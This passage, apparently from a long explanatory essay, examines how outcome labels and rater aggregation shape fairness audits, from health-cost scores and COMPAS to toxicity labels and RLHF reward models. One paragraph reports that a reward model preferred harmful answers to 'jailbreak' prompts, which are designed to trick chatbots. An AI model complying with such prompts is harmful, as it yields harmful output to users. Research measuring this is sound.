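| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible. The programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used models. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first label to the last. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) makes the general point that when models trained on different targets are about equally useful for allocating a scarce resource, a developer can choose among them based on fairness. Here the choice involves a trade-off, since the model trained on chronic conditions identifies fewer of the patients with high costs.

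Doctors did little to correct the scores. Among the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a statistically indistinguishable share. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The inputs and training process stayed the same.

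### How the disparity came to light

This case supports both kinds of audit. The researchers found the disparity by testing a finished model. They did not need to know how visits were billed, but they did need a measure of health that was separate from the label.

Knowing the label explained the result. An auditor who saw only that Black patients were sicker at the same score might have blamed a missing input or too few Black patients in the training data, and neither diagnosis would have led to the fix that worked. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without access to a model's training data, objective and prediction method, outsiders can only guess why a disparity arises.

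The review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* suggests that a metric that does not depend on the model's performance might have revealed the disparity earlier. Demographic parity, the best-known metric of this type, would have suggested a disparity in the opposite direction. Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and the model selected too few of them. It still selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients (they made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the automatically selected group), so an auditor using demographic parity might have concluded that the model favoured them.

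A developer can also compare candidate labels in advance. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied AEq, a metric related to how learnable each group's data are, to the same health data. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients, but among those classed as high-risk by chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, the difference was significant under every label. A developer can make this comparison only if a second label is already available.

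### Fraud, mistakes and arrests

Public agencies make the same substitution. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions built a model to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label, including honest mistakes. If disabled people must fill in more complicated forms and make more mistakes, a model could predict the label perfectly and still direct fraud investigators to them too often. Outside investigations later found that the model's errors differed by disability and age, among other characteristics.

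Amsterdam trained Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications, on the results of past investigations, so the labels were officials' judgments. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, points out that case workers may have wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants "investigation-worthy" more often than Dutch ones. None of the model's 15 inputs explicitly referred to gender or racial background, but leaving out such inputs does not correct any bias in the labels.

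Using a proxy outcome also affects estimates of how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) correctly argues that a constraint can make a model worse at predicting rearrest without making it worse at predicting reoffending, because parole conditions and racial disparities influence who gets rearrested. It also argues that anyone who believes COMPAS is biased in predicting reoffending should expect a fairness constraint not to reduce accuracy in predicting reoffending. This follows only if the constraint moves scores in the direction that corrects the label error, and by about the right amount. Fogliato and colleagues showed with the Pennsylvania sentencing data that a correction based on recorded outcomes can move scores in the wrong direction.

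Coston proposes a statistical test for whether a model predicts the wrong thing. The auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as a student's grades or employment after graduation, and one unacceptable outcome, such as race. After recalibrating the model's scores separately for each outcome, the auditor compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if its error is significantly larger for the unacceptable outcome than for every acceptable one. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference.

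This test does not require access to the true outcome, but the auditor has to choose the right unacceptable outcome. The health-cost model would probably have passed with race as the unacceptable outcome, since it was built to predict costs and no doubt predicted high costs better than race. To catch the problem, an auditor would have needed to name high cost as the unacceptable outcome and illness as the acceptable one, and anyone who thought to do so would already have suspected the label.

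Past decisions can also change the outcome itself. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that risk under historical decisions can differ from risk under an alternative decision. In the records, a patient who stayed well because a nurse visited every week may look like someone who never needed a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked that the care programme had no large effect on the health measures they used.

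### Outcomes that only some people have

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. The untested patient in the emergency department received a false 0, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually has no recorded outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

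Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 30 |
| – of these, repaid | 45 | 27 |
| – of these, defaulted | 5 | 3 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 50 | 70 |

In both groups, 90% of borrowers repaid, which looks even-handed, but the lender's records don't show how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose that 15 of those in group 1 would have. The lender then approved 45 of that group's 60 good applicants, or 75%. If 9 of the rejected applicants in group 2 would have repaid, the lender approved 27 of 36 good applicants, which is also 75%. But if 33 of them would have repaid, it approved only 27 of 60, or 45%.

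Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove for three fairness criteria that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. Checking equal opportunity only among accepted people cannot detect unfair approvals, because all of them were approved. The lender approved all 45 known good borrowers in group 1 and all 27 in group 2, so both true positive rates are 100%, however unfair the approvals were. Demographic parity is again unaffected.

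Testing a new model on old borrowers is less circular, but the result applies only to the kind of people the old process approved. Fawkes and colleagues argue that an auditor should, at a minimum, measure fairness on the population the model will serve. That population is not always obvious. For a hiring model, it could be the people who apply to one company or everyone who applies for similar jobs, and people may avoid applying to companies they expect to reject them.

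Lenders often fill in the blanks by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. The estimates bring their own bias. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for the share of a group who would repay, the error in the estimate is

r × ε,

where r is the group's rejection rate and ε is the average error among its rejected applicants. If the estimates are 10 percentage points too high for rejected applicants in both groups, the share of good applicants comes out 5 points too high in group 1 and 7 points too high in group 2. So equally good guesses about both groups still distort the comparison, because the lender guessed about more people in one of them.

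A better remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. The algorithm that Valdrighi and colleagues propose accepts a wider range of people to learn their outcomes. In partly simulated environments, it did about as well as an algorithm given every true label. A real lender using this approach would lose money when some of the additional borrowers defaulted. Without such data, an auditor can still calculate bounds like those for the hospital's hidden patients.

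*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a large American online lending platform using repayment records for 79,251 loans from 2019. The records cover only loans that were made, which limits what the audit can show. The outcome was profit, on the reasoning that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this test, the platform had charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much.

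An auditor who looked only at the platform's own targets might have reached the opposite conclusion, that it was overcharging Black borrowers and men, because it aimed for some of its highest returns on loans to them. But the platform set those targets from its estimates of risk. When Coots and colleagues built a similar risk model from the same inputs, their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women.

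The verdict applies only to the prices of loans the platform made. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and still pass the profit test. They also had to infer race and gender from names, which adds another kind of error.

### Where "no" becomes "yes"

Many labels begin as numbers, and somebody has to choose a cut-off. The best-known example in fairness research is UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

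In 1994, when the median American income was $26,000, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicted that nobody earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right about roughly three-quarters of the population but nearly nine-tenths of Black people and women. An ordinary model trained on the data was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. It was more accurate for these two groups mainly because so few of their members earned more than $50,000, so an auditor who compared accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model served them especially well.

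UCI Adult records only whether each person's income was above a single cut-off, so researchers could not use it to test others. Ding and colleagues had to trace the data back to the original survey. The documentation identified the source only as "1994 Census database", so they matched the dataset's columns one at a time to the survey's more than 400 candidate variables. They recovered the actual incomes, then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each step. The demographic parity gap and the gap in true positive rates both changed substantially.

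Adjusting the models to achieve demographic parity or equal opportunity also reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A researcher who tested a method only on UCI Adult could conclude that fairness required little loss of accuracy. At high cut-offs, there were too few positive cases for the researchers to meaningfully compare how well different methods equalized true positive rates.

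Ding and colleagues published Folktables, a software package that builds datasets from newer census surveys. Its main income task covers 1.66 million people in 2018, all of them over 16 and employed. It keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that researchers can use it in place of UCI Adult, but it also offers other cut-offs. The $50,000 cut-off has a different meaning in the 2018 data, where about 37% of people earned more than that. Other developers could also let auditors test different cut-offs by storing the original numbers alongside the categories, which takes little effort at the time and saves auditors from having to reconstruct them later.

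### How long to wait for an outcome

Outcomes that take time to observe also need a cut-off date. In its analysis of COMPAS, ProPublica checked whether police rearrested defendants in Broward County, Florida, within two years. The defendants had received their risk scores in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica's arrest records ended around 1 April 2016. Defendants scored after 1 April 2014 could not have had two full years of follow-up, so they should all have been left out.

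Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had left out people with less than two years of follow-up only if the police had not rearrested them. Those it kept made up 998 of the 7,214 people in the file and raised the two-year rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
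| Recorded reoffending, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Reoffending among those rated high-risk, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Reoffending among those rated high-risk, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's best-known finding still holds after the correction. The mistake added only people who had reoffended, so it could not change the false positive rate. The true positive rate could have changed but hardly did, because the tool had rated 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the others as high-risk (which includes medium scores, as in ProPublica's analysis). The correction also barely changes the α that Fogliato and colleagues used to equalize reoffending between the races, because the gap in recorded rates is 12 percentage points in the original file and 13 in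 the corrected one.

The correction had a larger effect on the figures that COMPAS's defenders preferred. Among all defendants rated high-risk, the share who did not reoffend rises from 39% to 48%. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, had used ProPublica's file in its reply without noticing the mistake, although it had reason to look for faults in ProPublica's work. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of people in the file by the date of their risk score. People who did not reoffend disappeared from the graph after 1 April 2014, while those who reoffended remained.

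Even when the follow-up window is correct, its length can determine what an audit finds. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) follows 8,690 people from the same data from their release until they were rearrested, they returned to custody for another reason, or the records ended. It compares Black and white defendants within each of the tool's risk categories. Among people rated low-risk, the racial difference in rearrest became statistically significant at day 270. Over the full period, the probability of rearrest in this category was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. An auditor who followed these people for a year would therefore have reported a difference that was not detectable at six months.

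Sample size explains some of this. Fewer rearrests happen in six months than in a year, so an early difference could go undetected, and Han and colleagues found no significant difference at any time in the smaller medium- and high-risk groups. The result also conflicts with the usual reading of ProPublica's analysis, since a low score understated the risk of rearrest for Black defendants relative to white ones. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap, and mention differences in enforcement as another possibility. If enforcement is the reason, a longer follow-up would make the test more sensitive but would also make rearrest a more biased measure of reoffending.

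## Merging several people's judgments into one label

Labels for arrests, costs and incomes can be drawn from existing records, but a developer has to ask people to judge whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers usually pay several people, called raters or annotators, to judge each item and then merge their answers, as the hospital network did when it took a majority vote of three clinicians. A difference between groups in the merged label can come from how the individual raters judge or from the rule that combines their judgments.

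### Raters' judgments of African American English

Bias in individual judgments has been well studied in labels for toxicity, a broad term for hateful, abusive or offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers widely use to train detectors. In the first, at least three online workers labeled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the second, five workers labeled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

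Twitter accounts don't usually state the owner's race, so the researchers used dialect as a stand-in. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. A separate model, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on census data, used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in AAE. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

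The correlations alone do not prove that the workers were biased. The first collection began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech, which could have turned up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in the other. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed only the accompanying information. Three separate sets of workers rated 1,351 tweets from the two collections, with five ratings per tweet from each set. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the instructions for the third encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race.

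| Ratings of AAE tweets | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could offend someone": yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offends me": yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment shows that the labels depended on what the workers knew about the author, but it cannot establish which ratings were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and as Sap and colleagues note, some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A provenance auditor should therefore ask for the screen the workers saw as well as their instructions.

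The researchers also trained a detector on each collection. These are the results for the first, measured against the workers' own labels:

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wrongly predicted "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly predicted "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |

An auditor who compared accuracy would conclude that the detector worked better for AAE, but comparing false positive rates would reveal a large disparity, even with the biased labels. The true disparity is probably larger, because the detector most likely also flagged any harmless AAE tweets that workers had called offensive, and those would be false positives under correct labels.

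The same detector gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors on tweets from people who had reported their race. Using reported race helps because it avoids the dialect model. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) points out that inferring dialect from text is contested and that a model that learned it from Twitter may itself rely on stereotypes. The comparison does assume, as Sap and colleagues state, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups.

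*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five other sets of Twitter data. With all five sets, the classifiers tended to call AAE tweets abusive at substantially higher rates. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reduced the false positives by training a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of dialect, with little effect on its performance otherwise. This method corrects one model but doesn't change the labels, so the next developer to use them starts with the same problem. Language models used as raters can also be biased. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated AAE texts as more toxic.

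The evidence is mixed on whether hiring more Black raters would help. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (AAE). Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate these posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. They were also less likely to rate posts that were prejudiced against Black people as racist, and this correlation was much stronger, at −0.57. In a second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, conservative participants rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist.

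Two groups of raters can also give nearly the same average score for different reasons. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses a large hate-speech dataset in which white raters' scores averaged 0.07 and other raters' averaged 0.03, a trivial difference on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.3. But the content associated with higher scores differed between the two groups. A developer who checked only the averages would conclude that the groups were interchangeable.

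### When a majority vote widens the gap

Suppose each rater marks posts from one group as toxic with probability 0.6 and posts from another with probability 0.5. The gap between the groups is 0.10 for a single rater. With n raters voting independently, where n is odd, the probability that a majority marks a post as toxic is

P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

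where p is each rater's probability and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. For five raters and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. For p = 0.5 the sum is 0.5 whatever the size of the panel. So the gap is now about 0.18, although no rater has become more biased.

| Raters | Majority, p = 0.6 | Majority, p = 0.5 | Gap | Gap if p = 0.3 and 0.2 |
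|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

A larger panel moves any probability above one half towards 1 and any probability below one half towards 0. The gap between two probabilities therefore grows when they lie on opposite sides of one half, or when one of them is exactly one half, and eventually shrinks when both lie on the same side. In the last column, a panel of 25 gives almost no post a toxic label, so the gap is small.

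The table assumes that every post in a group is equally likely to be voted toxic. If all raters instead agreed on which posts were toxic, 60% of one group's and 50% of the other's, the gap would stay at 0.10 for any number of raters. Real posts include both clear and doubtful cases, so an auditor needs the votes on each post to work out how merging affected the gap.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove a limit on how large the gap can become. For raters who vote independently within each group,

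gap of the majority ≤ 0.469 × (sum of the raters' individual gaps) / √V.

V is the smaller of the two groups' sums of l(1 − l) over the raters, where l is the share of a group's items that a rater marks positive. For the five raters above, the individual gaps add up to 0.5 and V is 1.2, so the limit is 0.21, a little above the actual gap of 0.18. For 25 raters, the limit is 0.48 and the actual gap is 0.35.

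If all the raters share the same bias, the sum of their gaps grows in proportion to the number of raters, but √V grows only with the square root of that number, so the upper limit rises with panel size. Singer and colleagues conclude that majority vote in a small crowd accumulates bias rather than filtering it. That conclusion is too strong in general, because the real gap can be far below the limit. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a panel of 25, the limit is 0.59, while the real gap is 0.02.

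Their results for large crowds depend on how often each rater gives the correct label, supposing there is one. As raters join, the gap in the majority label converges exponentially fast to the gap in the true labels, provided that good raters outweigh bad ones. If good raters are correct with probability at least ½ + ε and everyone else might be wrong every time, the good raters must make up more than 1/(1 + 2ε) of the crowd. This threshold is two-thirds if good raters are right 75% of the time, and 83% if they are right 60% of the time.

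A majority vote improves on a single worker's label only if workers are more likely to be right than wrong. This must hold for each kind of item in each group, and a shared bias can prevent it. If 60% of the available workers would call a harmless tweet in African American English offensive, one worker mislabels it with probability 0.60, a majority vote of five with probability 0.68, and a majority vote of 25 with probability 0.85. Adding workers from the same pool therefore makes the dataset more consistent but makes the labels on such tweets less accurate. If only 40% of workers would make the mistake, adding more of them would make those labels more accurate.

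A weighted vote can do better than a majority vote. The optimal rule, Bayesian aggregation, gives more weight to raters who are usually right and reverses the votes of those who are usually wrong. It needs a continuing supply of raters whose accuracy is far enough above or below 50%. In simulations where most raters were wrong more often than right, this rule converged to the true gap and majority vote did not. However, the rule also requires knowing how accurate each rater is on each group's items. Singer and colleagues calculated this from the true labels, which developers seldom have when they need a vote.

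### What the winning label discards

A dataset that stores only the majority label gives the same label to a post that all five raters called toxic and one that only three did. More information is lost when the same raters are repeatedly outvoted. Suppose one rater in five speaks the dialect the posts are written in and disagrees with the other four about the same 100 posts. None of the labels on those posts reflect her view, although she supplied a fifth of the judgments. A model that reproduces the majority labels on those posts would score 100% in an audit that used those labels and 0% in one that used hers.

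Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such losses in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in the same 350 conversations. The dataset includes all 43,050 judgments and the raters' demographic details. The researchers described each conversation by its topics and behaviours, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. For each group of raters, they then fitted a short list of rules to predict which combinations of these features the group's majority would call unsafe. They compared each list with one fitted to the majority of all raters.

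Most groups had their own rules for identifying conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Groups also differed from each other. For example, one reply suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice. College-educated raters called it unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less accepted it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographics cause these differences, and they warn against using group results to predict what an individual will think.

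The method detects disagreement in only one direction, because its rules can mark a conversation as unsafe but never as safe. The researchers suggest extending a safety policy by adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. This would catch harms that the majority overlooks, but it would not help with AAE, where the complaint is that raters flag too much. Adding more reasons to flag could make that problem worse.

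Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and found that majority vote was standard practice. They object to the usual measures of agreement, such as Fleiss' kappa, because a developer can raise them by removing the raters or items that cause disagreement. They also report that documentation rarely records the small decisions workers make, such as how to treat a near miss. Their claim that the vote typically favours a Western, white and male view is harder to accept in general, because which view wins depends on the question and the panel. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, for example, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how they rated African American English.

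### How chat models combine preferences

Developers of chatbots collect a different kind of judgment. A rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score u, so that the scores predict the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses the Bradley–Terry model to train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model receives the answers but usually not the identity of the person who chose, so it must give each answer a single score even when people disagree.

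*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter prefers it to another candidate. In an election with three candidates, each voter's first choice gets two points, the second choice gets one and the last gets none.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

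| | Preferred to red by | Preferred to green by | Preferred to blue by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first and blue beats each of the other colours in a direct vote. Red does well because nobody ranks it last.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the training optimum, each answer's predicted chance of winning, averaged over the other answers, equals the average share of comparisons it actually wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance against every other answer, so an answer with a higher average share of wins must have a higher score. That average share is the Borda count on a different scale.

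The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a separate score for each answer that can take any value. In practice, developers have a few comparisons for each question, and their reward models must generalize to answers that nobody has rated. The last stage of training also penalizes the chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour, so in the example it would become more likely to answer "red" but would not always do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a close match with Borda count in a small synthetic experiment.

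A developer can reverse the result by collecting the comparisons differently. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for answers that appear with unequal frequency, so wins against common answers count for more. Under their formula, red wins among the five people only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers sampled for comparison. Otherwise blue wins. How often green appears in the comparisons can therefore decide between red and blue, even though nobody puts green first.

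The result also depends on when the judgments are merged. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train on the winners. This produces a different rule, called Copeland, which counts how many opponents an answer beats by majority. Blue beats two, red one and green none, so blue now wins, even though the people and their opinions are the same. An auditor who sees only that a chatbot prefers red cannot tell whether most people wanted red or whether red won because of how the votes were counted.

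Preferences also differ in strength, which a choice between two answers does not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain twenty units. Showing it gives an average benefit of 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Training ranks answers by average benefit if the variation between people is of the same kind for every answer, but that condition does not hold here. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

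Dialect bias may enter reward models as well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on texts that software had translated into African American Language (another name for AAE). On these texts, the models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting which answer people had preferred, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals. But only six favoured the mainstream version on pairs that people had written or translated, so unnatural translations may explain part of the effect. Mire and colleagues did not trace either result to particular raters, and they note that little is public about who rates the answers in most preference datasets.

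### Keeping, modelling or adjusting the votes

The simplest remedy is to release every rater's judgment and let users of the data decide how to merge them. DICES does this, as do two datasets that *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) describes. One contains toxicity labels for 299 texts from 1,082 people, and the other has ratings of 1,500 comments from 262 people recruited to roughly represent the American population. Both include the raters' gender, race and education. With such data an auditor can recalculate a fairness score under a different voting rule, or with some raters left out, and report how much it changes. But the second dataset has only 65 raters who are not white, so finer comparisons would rely on very few people.

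Developers can also model each rater separately. Munir and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the composition of a simulated panel and a model predicts its verdict. In a study they cite, changing the panel's composition changed 14% of toxicity classifications.

Even if nobody recorded the raters' identities, a model can still be used to detect that relevant information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons came from people judging helpfulness and half from people judging harmlessness, without labeling which was which for the model. In one version, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which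 indicates that the combined data mix different standards.

The ranges can be used to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Another version of the alternative, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13.4%. It judged helpfulness with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method can identify which answers are disputed, but not who disputes them or why.

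Another option is to change the voting rule, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose *maximal lotteries*. If one answer beats every other in head-to-head votes, this rule chooses it. Otherwise, it assigns probabilities to several answers. For the five people, it always chooses blue. It follows majorities more reliably than Borda count does, but a majority would still vote down the Pell Grant information.

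Finally, a developer can require the merged labels to satisfy a fairness criterion. Singer and colleagues' method, FairCrowd, starts with the estimated probability that each item's true label is positive, which for majority vote is the share of positive votes. An item normally becomes positive if that probability exceeds one half. FairCrowd raises this threshold for one group and lowers it for the other by the smallest amount that brings the demographic parity gap within a chosen limit. Five raters can produce only six different shares, so many items may fall exactly on a threshold. The method then assigns some of their labels at random.

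The researchers tested it on several datasets, including people's predictions of whether 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend. Starting from majority vote, it narrowed the racial gap there with almost no change in F1, a measure that combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives found. On most other tests, a stricter limit reduced F1. The stable F1 on the COMPAS data is weaker evidence than it appears, because the labels were compared with recorded reoffending, which has all the problems of arrest records.

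FairCrowd also assumes that the groups should have similar rates of positive labels. If the true rates differ, it introduces errors. Once a developer has used it, the demographic parity gap in the labels reflects the chosen limit and no longer shows how the raters judged. An auditor needs the original votes and a record of the adjustment to recover that information.

### Disagreement that is plain error

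Some dissenting raters have made a mistake, and majority vote is good at removing independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. A developer who treats every dissent as a valuable perspective would lose this benefit.

Oesterling and colleagues found clear mistakes in DICES. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, but some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Other disagreements came from vague instructions. The policy did not specify whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful remark, and some raters thought it was not. The researchers recommend better training to address mistakes, clearer rules to address vague instructions, and deliberation where people hold different values. A single majority label does not show which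 of these three causes led to a disagreement, so even a developer who believes that most disagreement is error needs the individual judgments to show it.

The claim that disagreement is meaningful needs testing as well. In Chua, Lee and colleagues' *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether chatbot answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable. For each of 107 questions, three people judged three answers. For 79% of the questions, at least two people approved of at least two of the answers, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues connect this to Malaysia's cultural and regional diversity. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would show the same pattern, so the 79% figure could equally result from indifference. The participants'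 written reasons are better evidence, as are examples such as the date of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

Some mistakes come from not understanding the material. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two raters who labelled tweets without written criteria rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5, and one said that much of the African American English was hard to understand. Two raters who had five hours of training with written criteria reported 4.5 and 4. These four self-reports do not measure accuracy. Where the truth is available for a sample of items, Bakalar and colleagues recommend signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It measures separately how well a rater distinguishes two kinds of item and how readily the rater says yes. A rater who says yes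 more readily for one group's posts has a different problem from one who cannot understand them.

Raters can also all make the same errors on one group, and voting does not remove those errors. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to compare how well speech-recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft served urban and rural speakers in India. They recorded 112 students who spoke English as a second language and hired experienced freelance transcribers to write the reference text. They measured the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript.

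On the first transcripts, the software did markedly worse for rural students. The disparity disappeared after the researchers checked the transcripts against the recordings, undid corrections to the students' grammar, and added missing filler words and half-finished words. Rural students had made more grammatical errors, and the transcribers, who were all urban, had corrected them despite instructions not to. Suppose a student says "she go to market" and the software writes exactly that. If the transcriber has written "she goes to the market", the software is scored as making one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%.

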